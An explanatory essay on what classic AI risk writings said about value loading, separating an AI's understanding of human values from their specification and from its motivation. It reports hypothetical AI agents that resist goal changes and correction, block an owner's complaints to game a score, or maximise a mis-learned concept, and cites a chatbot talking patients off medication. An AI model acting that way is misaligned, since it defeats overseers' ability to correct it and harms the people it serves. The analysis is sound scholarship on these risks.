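# What classic AI risk texts said about the difficulty of value loading

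## The question and the distinctions it needs

Value loading is the task of getting an artificial agent to pursue a chosen value as its final goal. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who discussed the problem at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Between 2007 and 2017, Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger explained why they expected this to be hard to do with machines much more capable than people. The last three wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that began as the Singularity Institute. Their essays, papers and talks, along with Bostrom's book, are the classic texts on the subject.

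Readers now disagree about what the classic AI risk texts claimed. Some think the texts claimed that human values are hard to represent in a machine because they are too intricate for anyone to write down. Others think the texts assumed that an advanced machine would understand human values without much trouble, and claimed that the hard part would be making it act on them. The disagreement matters because a machine that understands human values well is evidence against the first claim but little or no evidence against the second.

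Such machines now exist, at least for ordinary cases. For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4.5 how appropriate Americans would find 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Its estimates were closer to the average ratings than the answers of any of the 555 people who had supplied the ratings. Some readers conclude that results like this refute the older arguments, and others reply that prediction was never the hard part. Matthew Barnett's essay on the dispute, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), set off a long argument because it fully agreed with neither side.

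### Understanding, specification and motivation

A cleaning robot can illustrate the three words that distinguish the rival readings. The robot's owner has gone to work and left handwritten notes spread over her desk.

The robot *understands* her values to the extent that it can predict what she wants or would approve of, whether or not the prediction affects what it pursues. After some months of complaints, it can predict that she will complain if it throws the notes away. Many people use "understand" to mean more than this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strict usage on which moral competence requires motivation and concern for others, and current language models lack that competence. Strimling and colleagues likewise distinguish what they measured from "genuine, human-like social understanding". The thinner sense is more useful here because the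 dispute over the classic texts is about whether the ability to predict brings anything else with it, and a definition that included concern would settle that question in advance.

Even the thin sense involves predicting people's reasons as well as their verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares the judgments and reasons that human annotators and language models gave for 500 short moral cases. The three strongest models matched the human majority's verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of the cases, but their reasons matched less well. In the commonsense cases, the overlap in the moral principles they picked averaged 0.35 between a model and a person, on a scale where 1 means identical choices, and only 0.42 between two people. Models therefore differed from people not much more than people differed from one another. The models agreed with one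 another far more (0.69), which is odd and perhaps worrying. Neither the verdicts nor the stated reasons show what a model would pursue if it had a goal of its own.

*Specification* means having human values in an explicit form that can serve as a machine's goal. MIRI also called the task value identification. For the robot, this would be a written rule that scores every possible state of the flat and ranks the states as the owner would, perhaps with notes in a tidy stack above notes left alone, and both far above notes in the bin. The robot's ability to predict complaints is not yet such a rule. Barnett distinguishes understanding from specification by the access we have to the values. A machine that merely understands our values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas someone who has the specification can look up the value of any outcome. A specification can also exist without the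 robot understanding it, for example if the owner writes an excellent rule on a sheet of paper that the robot cannot read.

*Motivation* is what the system pursues as its final goal. Suppose the manufacturer wrote a good rule and stored it in the robot's memory, but the part of the program that selects actions maximises the area of clear surface. The robot has the right rule on file, predicts the complaint and misunderstands nothing, but it still bins the notes because a bare desk scores higher than a covered one.

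Yudkowsky and Soares give a real case of this in *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that ChatGPT seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication, yet it has talked such people out of taking it. The case is suggestive but ambiguous, because a chatbot that answers a general question correctly may fail to recognise that the answer applies to the person it is talking to, and that would be a failure of prediction.

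The older discussions contain little about one further combination, motivation without specification. A robot might leave the notes alone, reliably and for the right reasons, even though nobody had written down a rule and nobody could. People come to have decent values in roughly this way.

People were already both conflating and distinguishing these tasks soon after Bostrom's book came out. In early 2015, a participant in an online reading group on the book asked, under the post *Superintelligence 20*, which of three tasks "value loading" named: working out what we want, stating it formally, or making it the AI's motivation. Someone answered that it was the last. Another participant then remarked that nearly all the difficulty must lie in the first two, since a fully formal statement of our values would already be most of the way to machine code. That remark was natural given the kind of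 machine people had in mind, though it sounds strange to anyone who has watched engineers struggle to make a language model behave.

### The machine the authors had in mind

The machine has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and it tries to make that number as high as it can. Omohundro (2009) took this idea from economics in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on how advanced AI would behave. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, so she drives in circles and burns fuel without ending up better off by her own standards.

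For an action a, the quantity that the agent maximises is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to an outcome if it takes the action, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The three notions above have definite places in this formula. Understanding belongs to P, which includes the probability that the owner will complain. Specification is the work of writing U. Motivation is U as well, because nothing else in the formula ranks one outcome above another.

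In the robot's case, with invented numbers, U is the clear surface in square metres. Binning the notes yields 10 and carries a 95 per cent chance of a complaint, while stacking them yields 9 and carries a 5 per cent chance. The robot bins the notes. Predicting a complaint with 99.9 per cent confidence would not change its choice, because U does not include complaints. If the programmer subtracts 5 points for each complaint, binning scores 10 − 4.75 = 5.25 and stacking scores 9 − 0.25 = 8.75, so the robot would stack the notes if those were its only options. But it could also bin the notes and block the owner's messages so that no complaint can arrive, which scores the full 10. The better the robot is at predicting people, the more likely it is to find that option.

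In this scenario, programmers have to write U early, when they build the *seed AI*, a limited first program that is expected to improve itself until it is superintelligent. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a MIRI paper, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) describe the plan as programming the goal system to want what we want before the AI improves itself beyond our control. In a footnote, they specify that they mean a future design with "a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs", not the reinforcement learners of their day, which only maximise a reward signal.

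If we waited to correct a machine's goal until it was clever enough to help, it would by then have a reason to stop us. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal in the future, so by the standard of that goal, changing it is usually a loss. A robot that maximises clear surface has a reason to resist being reprogrammed to spare the notes if it can foresee that less surface would then be clear. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that takes on a new final goal so that others can trust its promises, or discards part of a goal that takes too many resources to store. None of the exceptions gives an agent a general reason to accept the goal its makers wish they had written.

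One version of *Seed AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, draws a hopeful conclusion from the same reasoning: a seed that starts with a friendly goal and predicts well enough will stay safe indefinitely. Its safety then depends on what the programmers put in at the start.

The goal slot is the place where U goes. The machine pursues whatever is in the slot, so an error of specification is also an error of motivation. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate this with a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable being that will enforce any consistent moral theory throughout the universe exactly as stated. If it is given the theory that pleasure is the only good, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each replaying the most pleasurable experience there is. The genie is perfectly obedient. The disaster can accurately be described either as the instructor's failure to state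 what people value or as the genie's indifference to what people value.

I suspect that much of the present dispute begins with that double description.

Muehlhauser and Helm's wording makes it easy to confuse what a machine understands with what it is motivated to do. They write that the genie "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values", which sounds like a limit on comprehension. A few lines later, they write that common sense will not mediate a machine's pursuit of its goals, which is a point about motivation.

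A trained neural network has no such slot. Engineers choose a way of scoring outputs and adjust billions of numerical weights until the outputs score well, but the scoring method is not part of the finished network. If the network pursues anything, that goal results from the training, and it may match the score, what the engineers hoped for, or neither. Specification and motivation can therefore differ, as they did in the robot with the good rule on file. Looking back on his essay a year later, Barnett wrote that people around 2015 commonly pictured a goal that programmers might write directly in a language like Python or C++. Language models do not fit that picture, and in his view they mostly carry out what a user meant.

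Omohundro would not have thought the contrast decisive. He said that his argument covered every design, including neural nets, and he granted that builders might at first leave the goals implicit in an algorithm. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, he argues that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. If he is right, a trained system might end up with a goal slot that it filled itself. But his argument leaves open which goal a trained system would have when that process began.

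Some people reject the distinction between understanding and motivation for language models. *The dissolution of AI safety* argues that a text generator has no hidden state that could hold an opinion different from the one it prints, so a model whose output consistently reflects human value judgments is aligned by definition. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. The model's weights persist between outputs and determine what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. Consistently good answers are evidence, perhaps strong evidence, of how it will behave on those inputs, but they don't make it aligned by definition.

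### The objection from intelligence

The classic authors met one objection again and again. In general form it runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence is dangerous because it can predict and outmanoeuvre people.
2. Nobody can predict people that well without understanding what they mean and what they value.
3. So a superintelligence would know that its designers did not intend the disastrous reading of their instructions.
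4. So it would not act on that reading.

Steps 1 to 3 concern understanding, and step 4 concerns motivation. The argument needs a premise linking the two, and there are two candidates. One is that knowing what the designers meant is enough to make an AI obey. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts this, since it holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not mean it is easy to give a superintelligence a goal that respects human beings. Richard Loosemore made a version of the objection that Bensinger answered in 2013.

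The other candidate is more modest and, to my mind, harder to dismiss.

 

In a review that *Superintelligence 20* reproduces, the computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks that once an AI understands human morality, getting it to follow that morality poses no great technical difficulty. He does not assume that intelligence alone would make it good. He reasons that an AI able to manipulate people expertly must already know what they consider moral, so its makers can use that knowledge. Davis proposes that they choose a set of admirable people who are dead, so that the AI cannot influence their preferences, and instruct it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He concedes that this requires an AI with very powerful understanding, but replies that Bostrom's own solutions do too.

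One participant in the reading group noticed that if Davis's instruction identifies the admirable people by pointing to certain books, the AI could rewrite the books. A careful programmer might close that loophole. On the classic texts' account, the order of events is a more serious problem. The instruction has to become the machine's goal, but the machine would understand "disapproved of" only after running for some time with a goal already in place. Davis's proposal would look much better if the machine gained that understanding first, while people could still correct it.

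### What to ask of each text

The question "Did these writers think the AI would understand us?" is too coarse. It combines three questions: who must have knowledge of human values, in what form, and by when.

The programmers might need to have the knowledge themselves, or it might be enough for the machine to have it. The knowledge might take the form of an ability to predict, an explicit function that people can inspect and use, or the goal that the machine actually pursues. The form also depends on what the machine may consult. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, says that an AI's preferences must contain a great deal of information if the AI has to be complete when its makers finish it and cannot look at humans again. This claim does not cover an AI that can keep asking people what they want.

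Even if a superintelligence understands everything about its makers, that understanding comes too late to help them if they needed it when they wrote the seed. *Superintelligence 20* considers leaving the machine switched off until it is intelligent enough to represent human values. The reply is that the machine probably acquires the necessary concepts by interacting with the world, so it has to be running to learn them, and while it runs it is already pursuing some goal.

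## Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007)

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) opens with a passage from the Open-Source Wish Project, an online attempt to word wishes so carefully that a malicious genie could not twist them. The project's "Wish For Immortality 1.1" asks for a body that heals "three sigmas faster than the average" and never loses a function to illness for more than ten days in a row, or fifteen in a year. Yudkowsky thinks such drafting is futile, and he explains why with a story about a wish-granting machine that has no mind. Some people cite the story as proof that he expected machines to lack common sense, and others deny that it proves this.

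### The Outcome Pump

The Outcome Pump is a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless the outcome the user specifies occurs. If the user specifies heads and then flips a coin, he sees heads because the device resets time whenever the coin lands tails. The device can't break the laws of physics, and if he asks for something too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before the outcome occurs.

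The pump's user can also make the chance of a reset depend on the outcome. Yudkowsky calls this a "future function", which assigns to each outcome the probability that the pump will reset time if that outcome occurs. In his example, a fair coin has a reset probability of 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails. On a single run, the probability of heads without a reset is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the probability of tails without a reset is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. After a reset, the coin is flipped again with the same probabilities, so the final result is 99 times as likely to be tails as heads.

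The same calculation works for any outcome o. If p(o) is its probability without the pump and r(o) is its reset probability, then its probability with the pump is

P(o) = p(o) × (1 − r(o)) / Σ p(o′) × (1 − r(o′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o′.

The pump's user doesn't need to know the best available outcome. Yudkowsky imagines a mysterious machine that spits out money, with a reset probability of 99.999999 per cent for $10 and 99.99999 per cent for $100. The chance of avoiding a reset is one in a hundred million for $10 and one in ten million for $100, so the pump multiplies the odds of $100 against $10 by ten. If larger sums have still lower reset probabilities, the result tends towards the largest sum the machine can produce.

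The future function serves the same purpose as an agent's utility function, but the pump has nothing like an agent's beliefs. It doesn't plan or predict. Events happen as physics allows, and the resets filter them.

### The burning building

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. The pump can't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. He holds up a photograph of his mother's head and shoulders, has the software select everything connected to them as the rest of her body, and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. He also shouts "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck. The gas main explodes and hurls her shattered body into the air, away from where the centre of the building had been.

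The wish had looked safe because people don't consider plans they would rate as extremely bad. Yudkowsky compares the user to some early biologists who thought only of the solutions they would have used themselves. They expected selection in favour of small subpopulations to produce animals that held back from breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

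The pump has a safeguard against bad results, an Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses the button. The user can't remember ever having pressed it. After the explosion he starts to reach for it, but a burning beam falls out of the sky and crushes him.

Some invented numbers show how the safeguard leads to the beam. Suppose that after an explosion there is a 99 per cent chance that he presses the button and a 1 per cent chance that something stops him, and that a press carries a reset probability of 99.9999 per cent. The chance that he presses the button and the future escapes the reset is then 0.99 × 0.000001, or about one in a million. The chance that something stops him remains one in a hundred. Given an explosion, the pump is therefore about 10,000 times more likely to settle on a future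 in which something stops him. The button filters out only futures in which he presses it, so one in which he dies before he can register his regret counts as a success. The cleaning robot that blocks its owner's complaints exploits the same gap, but it has to think of the trick, while the pump gets there without any thought.

### Why the patches don't end

Suppose the user forbids explosions by giving a reset probability of about 1 to any future in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume. His mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky imagines how the Open-Source Wish Project would word the wish. Its version defines the mother as the woman who gave birth to the user and shares half his genes. It forbids blowing up the building, making the walls crumble so that the building no longer has boundaries, and waiting until the fire is out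 so that a rescue worker can remove the body.

The user makes each of these patches in the same way. He imagines an event, foresees that his mother would be dead, dislikes that, and forbids the event. He works out that blowing up a burning building with his mother inside is a bad idea from more general concerns, rather than from a statement already stored in his brain, but he adds only the verdict to the wish. If he continues like this, the wish becomes what Yudkowsky calls a "giant lookup table" of his judgements of every possible path through time.

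Yudkowsky likens this to programming a machine to do arithmetic by entering the sums one at a time: fifteen plus fifteen is thirty, fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one. A table of sums for the whole numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries and is no help with 1,000. The method of carrying digits that children learn at school fits on a page and works for numbers of any size. The comparison suggests that the user fails because he is trying to copy out his judgements one by one instead of the finite procedure that generates them. Yudkowsky doesn't explain in the essay how to get that procedure into a machine.

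### How large a safe wish would have to be

The user wanted his mother to go on living, but he asked for her to be further from a point. Yudkowsky uses a long series of cases to show that the user wanted more than her survival. Her health counts, so a rescue that leaves her badly burned is worse than one that doesn't. Her state of mind counts too, so having a giant purple monster seize her and carry her out is worse than having a firefighter lead her to safety, though much better than leaving her in the fire. It would be acceptable for the family dog to die after running to alert a fireman, but better if it lived.

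Yudkowsky then poses harder cases. Would the mother's life be worth that of a convicted murderer, and does it matter whether he dies trying to save her? Would it be worth every surviving copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G Minor? What if she has a terminal illness and will die in eighteen months anyway? What if the rescuers can save only her head, and a cryonics team is waiting outside to freeze it?

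Few people could answer all of these questions with confidence, and no one making a wish could predict which ones the pump will make relevant.

Yudkowsky measures the size of the problem by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Here the output is all the judgements the user would make. Since the user's brain is finite, some finite program would produce them, but Yudkowsky warns that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small". He gives no estimate of the length, but he rejects two popular ways of shortening the description, the claims that people really value only happiness or only reproductive fitness. He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", an idea he developed in later essays on the complexity and fragility of value.

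Yudkowsky divides genies into three kinds: those that will safely grant the request "do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those with little power or intelligence. He puts the Outcome Pump in the second group. A safe genie shares all of the wisher's criteria for judging outcomes, so nobody needs to wish for anything, and the genie would go to fetch the mother without being asked.

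Sharing a person's criteria requires more than doing what that person should wish for. A nurse can arrange a religious patient's last days exactly as he would want without holding any of his religious beliefs. Yudkowsky treats the two as the same in this essay, but it matters a great deal to a builder whether a machine must have human values or only defer to people who have them.

The claim that no wish to the pump is safe also looks too strong. One commenter under the essay argues that the pump's outcome still depends on what was likely to happen anyway, and that firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out. The commenter proposes a gentler wish, in which the reset probability is 0 if the mother is more than 100 metres from the building twenty minutes from now and 0.999 otherwise.

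Suppose, using invented figures, that without the pump there is a 10 per cent chance that firefighters bring her out, a 0.01 per cent chance that an explosion does, and an 89.99 per cent chance that she stays inside. After the resets, the relative weights are 0.1 for the firefighters, 0.0001 for the explosion and about 0.0009 for staying inside, so the firefighters save her about 99 per cent of the time. But if the user rewards distance so steeply that the explosion, which throws her further, counts 10,000 times as much as an ordinary rescue, the explosion's weight rises to 1, ten times that of the firefighters.

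Other commenters replied that the pump draws on the probabilities of physics, which may be very different from what a person would expect. They disagreed about which small disturbance would most easily grant the wish. One favoured a chemical chain reaction in the building, while another thought it would take less to change the firefighters' minds or corrupt the pump's own sensors. That disagreement probably can't be settled, because the device is fictional, but the objection still limits Yudkowsky's conclusion. How much of a person's morality a wish must contain depends on how hard the device pushes towards extreme scores, and a crude wish may do well enough if the device pushes gently. Yudkowsky was thinking of very hard pushes. A more powerful genie, he writes, might fling the mother out of the Solar System, and a more intelligent one might do something no human would think of, just as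 a chimpanzee would never think of a nuclear weapon.

### What the story implies about understanding

An early LessWrong commenter, quinesie, summarised the essay as saying that the pump is a bad idea because "it can't understand what it is that you really want", and compared the pump to an AI that naively maximises paperclips because people said they wanted paperclips. The pump can't understand what its user wants, but it has no intelligence, so the story can't show that an intelligent machine would have the same trouble. The pump also doesn't misinterpret "Get my mother out of the building!", because it never receives that sentence.

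Giving the pump a mind would not, by itself, save the mother. As with the cleaning robot, even if the pump perfectly predicted the user's horror, that would change nothing as long as the future function contained only the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The result would improve only if the user could make the future function depend on such predictions.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay. He wrote that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to find human values very difficult to understand or predict. He called that claim obviously false and pointed out that the central example isn't an AI, as it would have been if he were writing about what AIs can't do. He wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters to a larger argument because it affects what people would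 need to get a superintelligence to want.

The 2007 text supports much of the note. Yudkowsky says that the pump isn't sentient and doesn't take instructions in English, and he never suggests that a powerful genie would be ignorant. He requires a safe genie to "share the same values" as the wisher, which is a condition on what the genie pursues. He adds that the wish "do what I should wish for" only runs "the genie's should function", meaning that the genie's own standard for deciding what to do already contains the right values.

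The denial that the story is about AI is less convincing, at least if one reads it broadly. A commenter points out that in *Lost Purposes*, another 2007 essay, Yudkowsky links to this one while describing people who wish "to the genie of an imagined AI". A review posted under Barnett's essay goes further, calling it implausible to deny that the story is a parable about AI. That criticism is too strong, because the note says only that the example isn't *literally* an AI, and then explains how the point bears on superintelligence.

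Another problem is that the larger argument the note mentions isn't in the essay. In 2007, Yudkowsky did not contrast predicting with wanting or describe a genie that knew what the user valued and ignored it. Readers who didn't know his other writings had little reason to draw that distinction themselves.

One commenter also doubts that the complexity of values can be a point about wanting rather than predicting, since algorithmic complexity is closely tied to how hard something is to learn to predict. The commenter is partly right, because if human judgements have no short description, a machine needs a lot of information both to predict them and to pursue them. But what people do next can show a machine that it predicted them badly, while no amount of observing people would give a machine that maximises distance any evidence that distance was the wrong thing to maximise. That reply would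 support Yudkowsky's note, although it too goes beyond what he wrote in the essay.

### Barnett's reading

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. He reads the 2007 essay as being about a different task, specification. He quotes the passage where the user has failed to ask for what he really wanted, and the remark that a finite message could describe all the judgements "you would make". He takes "the problem" to be one for the person writing the wish, who has to extract those judgements and put them into it.

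The plot fits this reading well. The user spends the whole story trying to describe a goal, and the pump carries out exactly what he enters. The Outcome Pump would be a strange example for an essay mainly about the difficulty of making a machine pursue a given goal, because the user gives it a goal by pressing Enter. Yudkowsky's later comments also support this reading. In an exchange with Barnett under the essay, he wrote that it illustrates how putting "crisp physical predicates on reality" won't work "to say what you want", which is a problem of specification.

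Barnett's phrase about putting the judgements into a wish fits the ending less well, because Yudkowsky ends with a genie that needs no wish, since it already has the right values. Still, he writes that the leaks in a wish can be plugged "only by including this entire structure", meaning the whole of the wisher's morality. This implies that a wish that included all of it would be safe, and producing that wish is the task Barnett describes.

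Barnett also thinks a machine that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would meet the essay's standard for a specification, because the essay places those judgements in an ordinary person's brain. He does not find it credible that Yudkowsky meant an ideal standard of value that ordinary people can only partly access.

The wish that Yudkowsky calls safe is "do what I *should* wish for", but what people should wish for may differ a good deal from what they would wish for. Some early commenters doubted that there was a fact about what a person would judge. One of them pointed out that people's answers can depend on the order of the questions and on what they happen to have studied. Another replied that these doubtful cases matter least. A genie might not know whether someone would prefer a 200-year life with a 20 per cent chance of a painful death or a 201-year life with a 21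 per cent chance, but that person would hardly mind a mistake. They would mind very much if the genie granted long life by turning them into a fungal colony, and the genie could easily guess that.

That reply makes ordinary human judgement look like a reasonable standard for many wishes. The reply is less reassuring about a device that searches a vast number of futures for the highest score, because such a search would tend to find a future that human judgement rates far too highly.

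The Outcome Pump story can't show whether it is harder to specify a goal or to motivate a machine to pursue it, because the pump pursues whatever the user enters in its future function, which works like the goal slot. Yudkowsky's note and Barnett's reading can therefore both describe the same act accurately. They differ only for machines that might not pursue the goal their makers wrote down, and the story contains no such machine.

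The story suggests that a wish can be short even when its target is complex. A full description of the mother's body would be enormous, but the user only holds up a photograph, and the scanners and software pick her out. If he could point to his values as easily, a short wish could cover them too. In 2007, the closest thing Yudkowsky offered to this was the request to "do what I should wish for", which works only on a genie that already has the right values. The next year he considered whether a machine could use examples to identify what people value.

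## Yudkowsky on learning values from examples (2008)

In 2008 Yudkowsky published two criticisms of the idea that a machine could learn human values from labelled examples. One takes up a few pages of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The other is the LessWrong essay *Magical Categories*. Both criticize a proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard read the chapter in draft and disputed it on public mailing lists in 2006, so both men's views on what an intelligent machine would know are well documented.

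### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected binding machines with laws like Isaac Asimov's. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He thought learning needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, and that people should choose those values for the machine.

Engineers would begin with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as innate emotions. Human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as values.

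Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since that might reward it for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He took as his model a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

The proposal seems to solve the problem with the Outcome Pump, because nobody has to describe happiness in words. People supply examples, a machine learns the concept from them, and the learned concept becomes the goal.

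### Smiling faces and tanks

In a 2003 message quoted in Hibbard's *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky objected that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy a machine that valued the outward signs of happiness. In his 2008 chapter, he replaced the mannequins with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" and asked whether a network trained to tell smiling people from frowning ones would put such a picture in the same class as a smiling person. If so, a superintelligence with that network as its goal might cover the galaxy in such pictures.

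He supports the objection with a famous story. The US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each, and tested it on the rest. It got every test photograph right. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

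The story is probably a legend. Yudkowsky could find no first-hand report, and he warns readers of this in both texts. The computer scientist Ed Fredkin later claimed to be its source in an email reproduced in the LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences*. He recalled hearing a speaker in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, describe a network that could detect tanks, and suggesting to the speaker that it had only learned to tell sunny pictures from cloudy ones. In his version, the tanks were in the sunny pictures. Even if he remembered correctly, he was guessing at what a network had learned, and his account doesn't show that an army project failed in the field. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post on the story's origins, notes that even early sources called it a legend, but it also mentions a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall that may describe the real research.

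The argument doesn't depend on the story. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake a technical failure: the code runs exactly as its programmers wrote it but doesn't do what they think it does. In the story the failure does little harm, because the Pentagon can hand the network back. Yudkowsky expects no second chance with an AI that has become more powerful than its programmers, since it may resist correction and would probably succeed.

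### Two rules that fit the same examples

*Magical Categories* explains why good test results prove little. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule for sorting images assigns yes or no to each one, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each labelled photograph rules out half of the remaining rules. After a hundred photographs, 2^(2^65,536 − 100) rules remain, all of which fit the training data perfectly.

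A learning program must therefore prefer some rules to others before it sees any data. Computer scientists call this preference its inductive bias. If the bias doesn't match the user's way of sorting, the program can learn the wrong rule without making a mistake in training.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a list of imaginary pictures, shortened here. Suppose the people labeling the pictures have rule A in mind, "a living person is smiling", but the network learns rule B, "there is an upturned curve below two dots".

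| Picture | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Three smiling people (training) | yes | yes |
| Four frowning people (training) | no | no |
| A boat and a car (training) | no | no |
| Another smiling person (test) | yes | yes |
| A molecular smiley face (new) | no | yes |

The network classifies every training and test example correctly. If it only sorted holiday photographs, nobody would notice the difference, because those photographs don't contain molecular smiley faces.

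The difference matters once a machine uses rule B to choose its actions. Suppose it tries to produce as many positive cases as possible. A weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it tells jokes and fetches slippers, as it would under rule A. A machine with advanced nanotechnology could make everyone on Earth smile, which scores about eight billion under either rule, or it could build tiny smiling faces out of carbon. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so if each face needs 10,000 of them, one gram yields 5 × 10¹⁸ faces. Rule A scores these faces at zero, but rule B scores them more than 600 million times as high as a world of happy people.

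A machine that searches for the highest score under rule B will concentrate its search where rule B gives the highest scores, and the cases that rule A excludes may be far easier to produce than the ones it allows. The machine may therefore end up producing excluded cases without any bad luck.

The number of rules that fit the data doesn't show that a network will learn a bad one. An equally enormous number fit when a network learns to recognise handwriting, and networks do that well. Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason to expect that a learner's bias will fail to match ours for values in particular. His reason is that the boundaries of concepts like "smile" depend on what people want. We exclude the molecular face from "smile" because we don't want an AI to make it, but someone sorting paintings would count the painted face of the Mona Lisa as smiling.

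Yudkowsky's best example is a moral one. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage, and people disagreed bitterly about whether to end her life support. An AI trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't learn from them whether ending it would be murder, because no ancient Greek was in her position and the considerations that make her case hard had no effect on how anyone labelled the pictures.

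This part of the argument is somewhat weaker now. Language models learn not from a few labelled snapshots but from a huge body of human writing, which includes arguments about hard medical cases and, very probably, about molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky's point still applies to cases that nobody has yet imagined or argued about, and he thought most of the borderline cases a superintelligence could create would be of this kind.

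### Would a superintelligence be fooled?

Hibbard replied in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than any person. It would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they make the AI clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

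Yudkowsky's first answer, on 6 June 2006, was that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks. He added that the result looks foolish only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so there is no separate AI to review the code and reject it if it seems wrong.

Hibbard then asked him whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Six days later, in his second answer, Yudkowsky said friendliness. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell tiny smiley faces from human smiles, as could an ordinary neural network, since the two images contain different pixels. But the AI also has to classify one as a good example and the other as a bad one, and doing that as Hibbard would requires information about Hibbard as well as the pictures.

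He reversed the tank story to show this. Suppose the researchers had wanted a weather detector and had trained a slightly different program on the same photographs with the same labels. They might have found that it detected tanks instead. They would then have complained that a really intelligent machine could tell a cloudy day from a sunny one. Such a machine could do so, but it couldn't learn from the photographs which difference the researchers cared about.

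Hibbard's reply to this, in an email of 15 June, was better than his first. He pointed out that people largely agree about classifications and rely on that agreement to understand one another. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being. He argued that an intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans".

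The argument depends on that "if". Hibbard had proposed such a design in 2004, with one layer in which people's agreement would reinforce the machine's concept of happiness, and another in which that learned concept would reinforce its behaviour. But "people's agreement" is a learned concept too, so adding a layer moves the problem from the meaning of happiness to the meaning of agreement. Yudkowsky had already suggested how the machine could get agreement wrong. It might fill space with tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

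The 2001 proposal is even weaker on this point, because the simple machines first learn what happiness looks like and the engineers then fix that result as the complex machine's goal. The goal stays the same even if the complex machine later gets better at recognising happiness. Hibbard had dropped this feature by 2006, and he told Yudkowsky that recognition should keep improving. That would help if the machine's improving knowledge revised its goal in the direction people wanted.

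Hibbard had also made a more hopeful argument in the 2003 exchange. He said that babies start with simple rewards such as warmth, milk and smiles, and grow up to love their mothers. He valued the happiness in his wife's voice, but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. Simple rewards can produce rich values in human brains, but a machine may generalise differently from the same rewards. Yudkowsky complained in 2006 that Hibbard was predicting the superintelligence's behaviour by imagining himself in its place.

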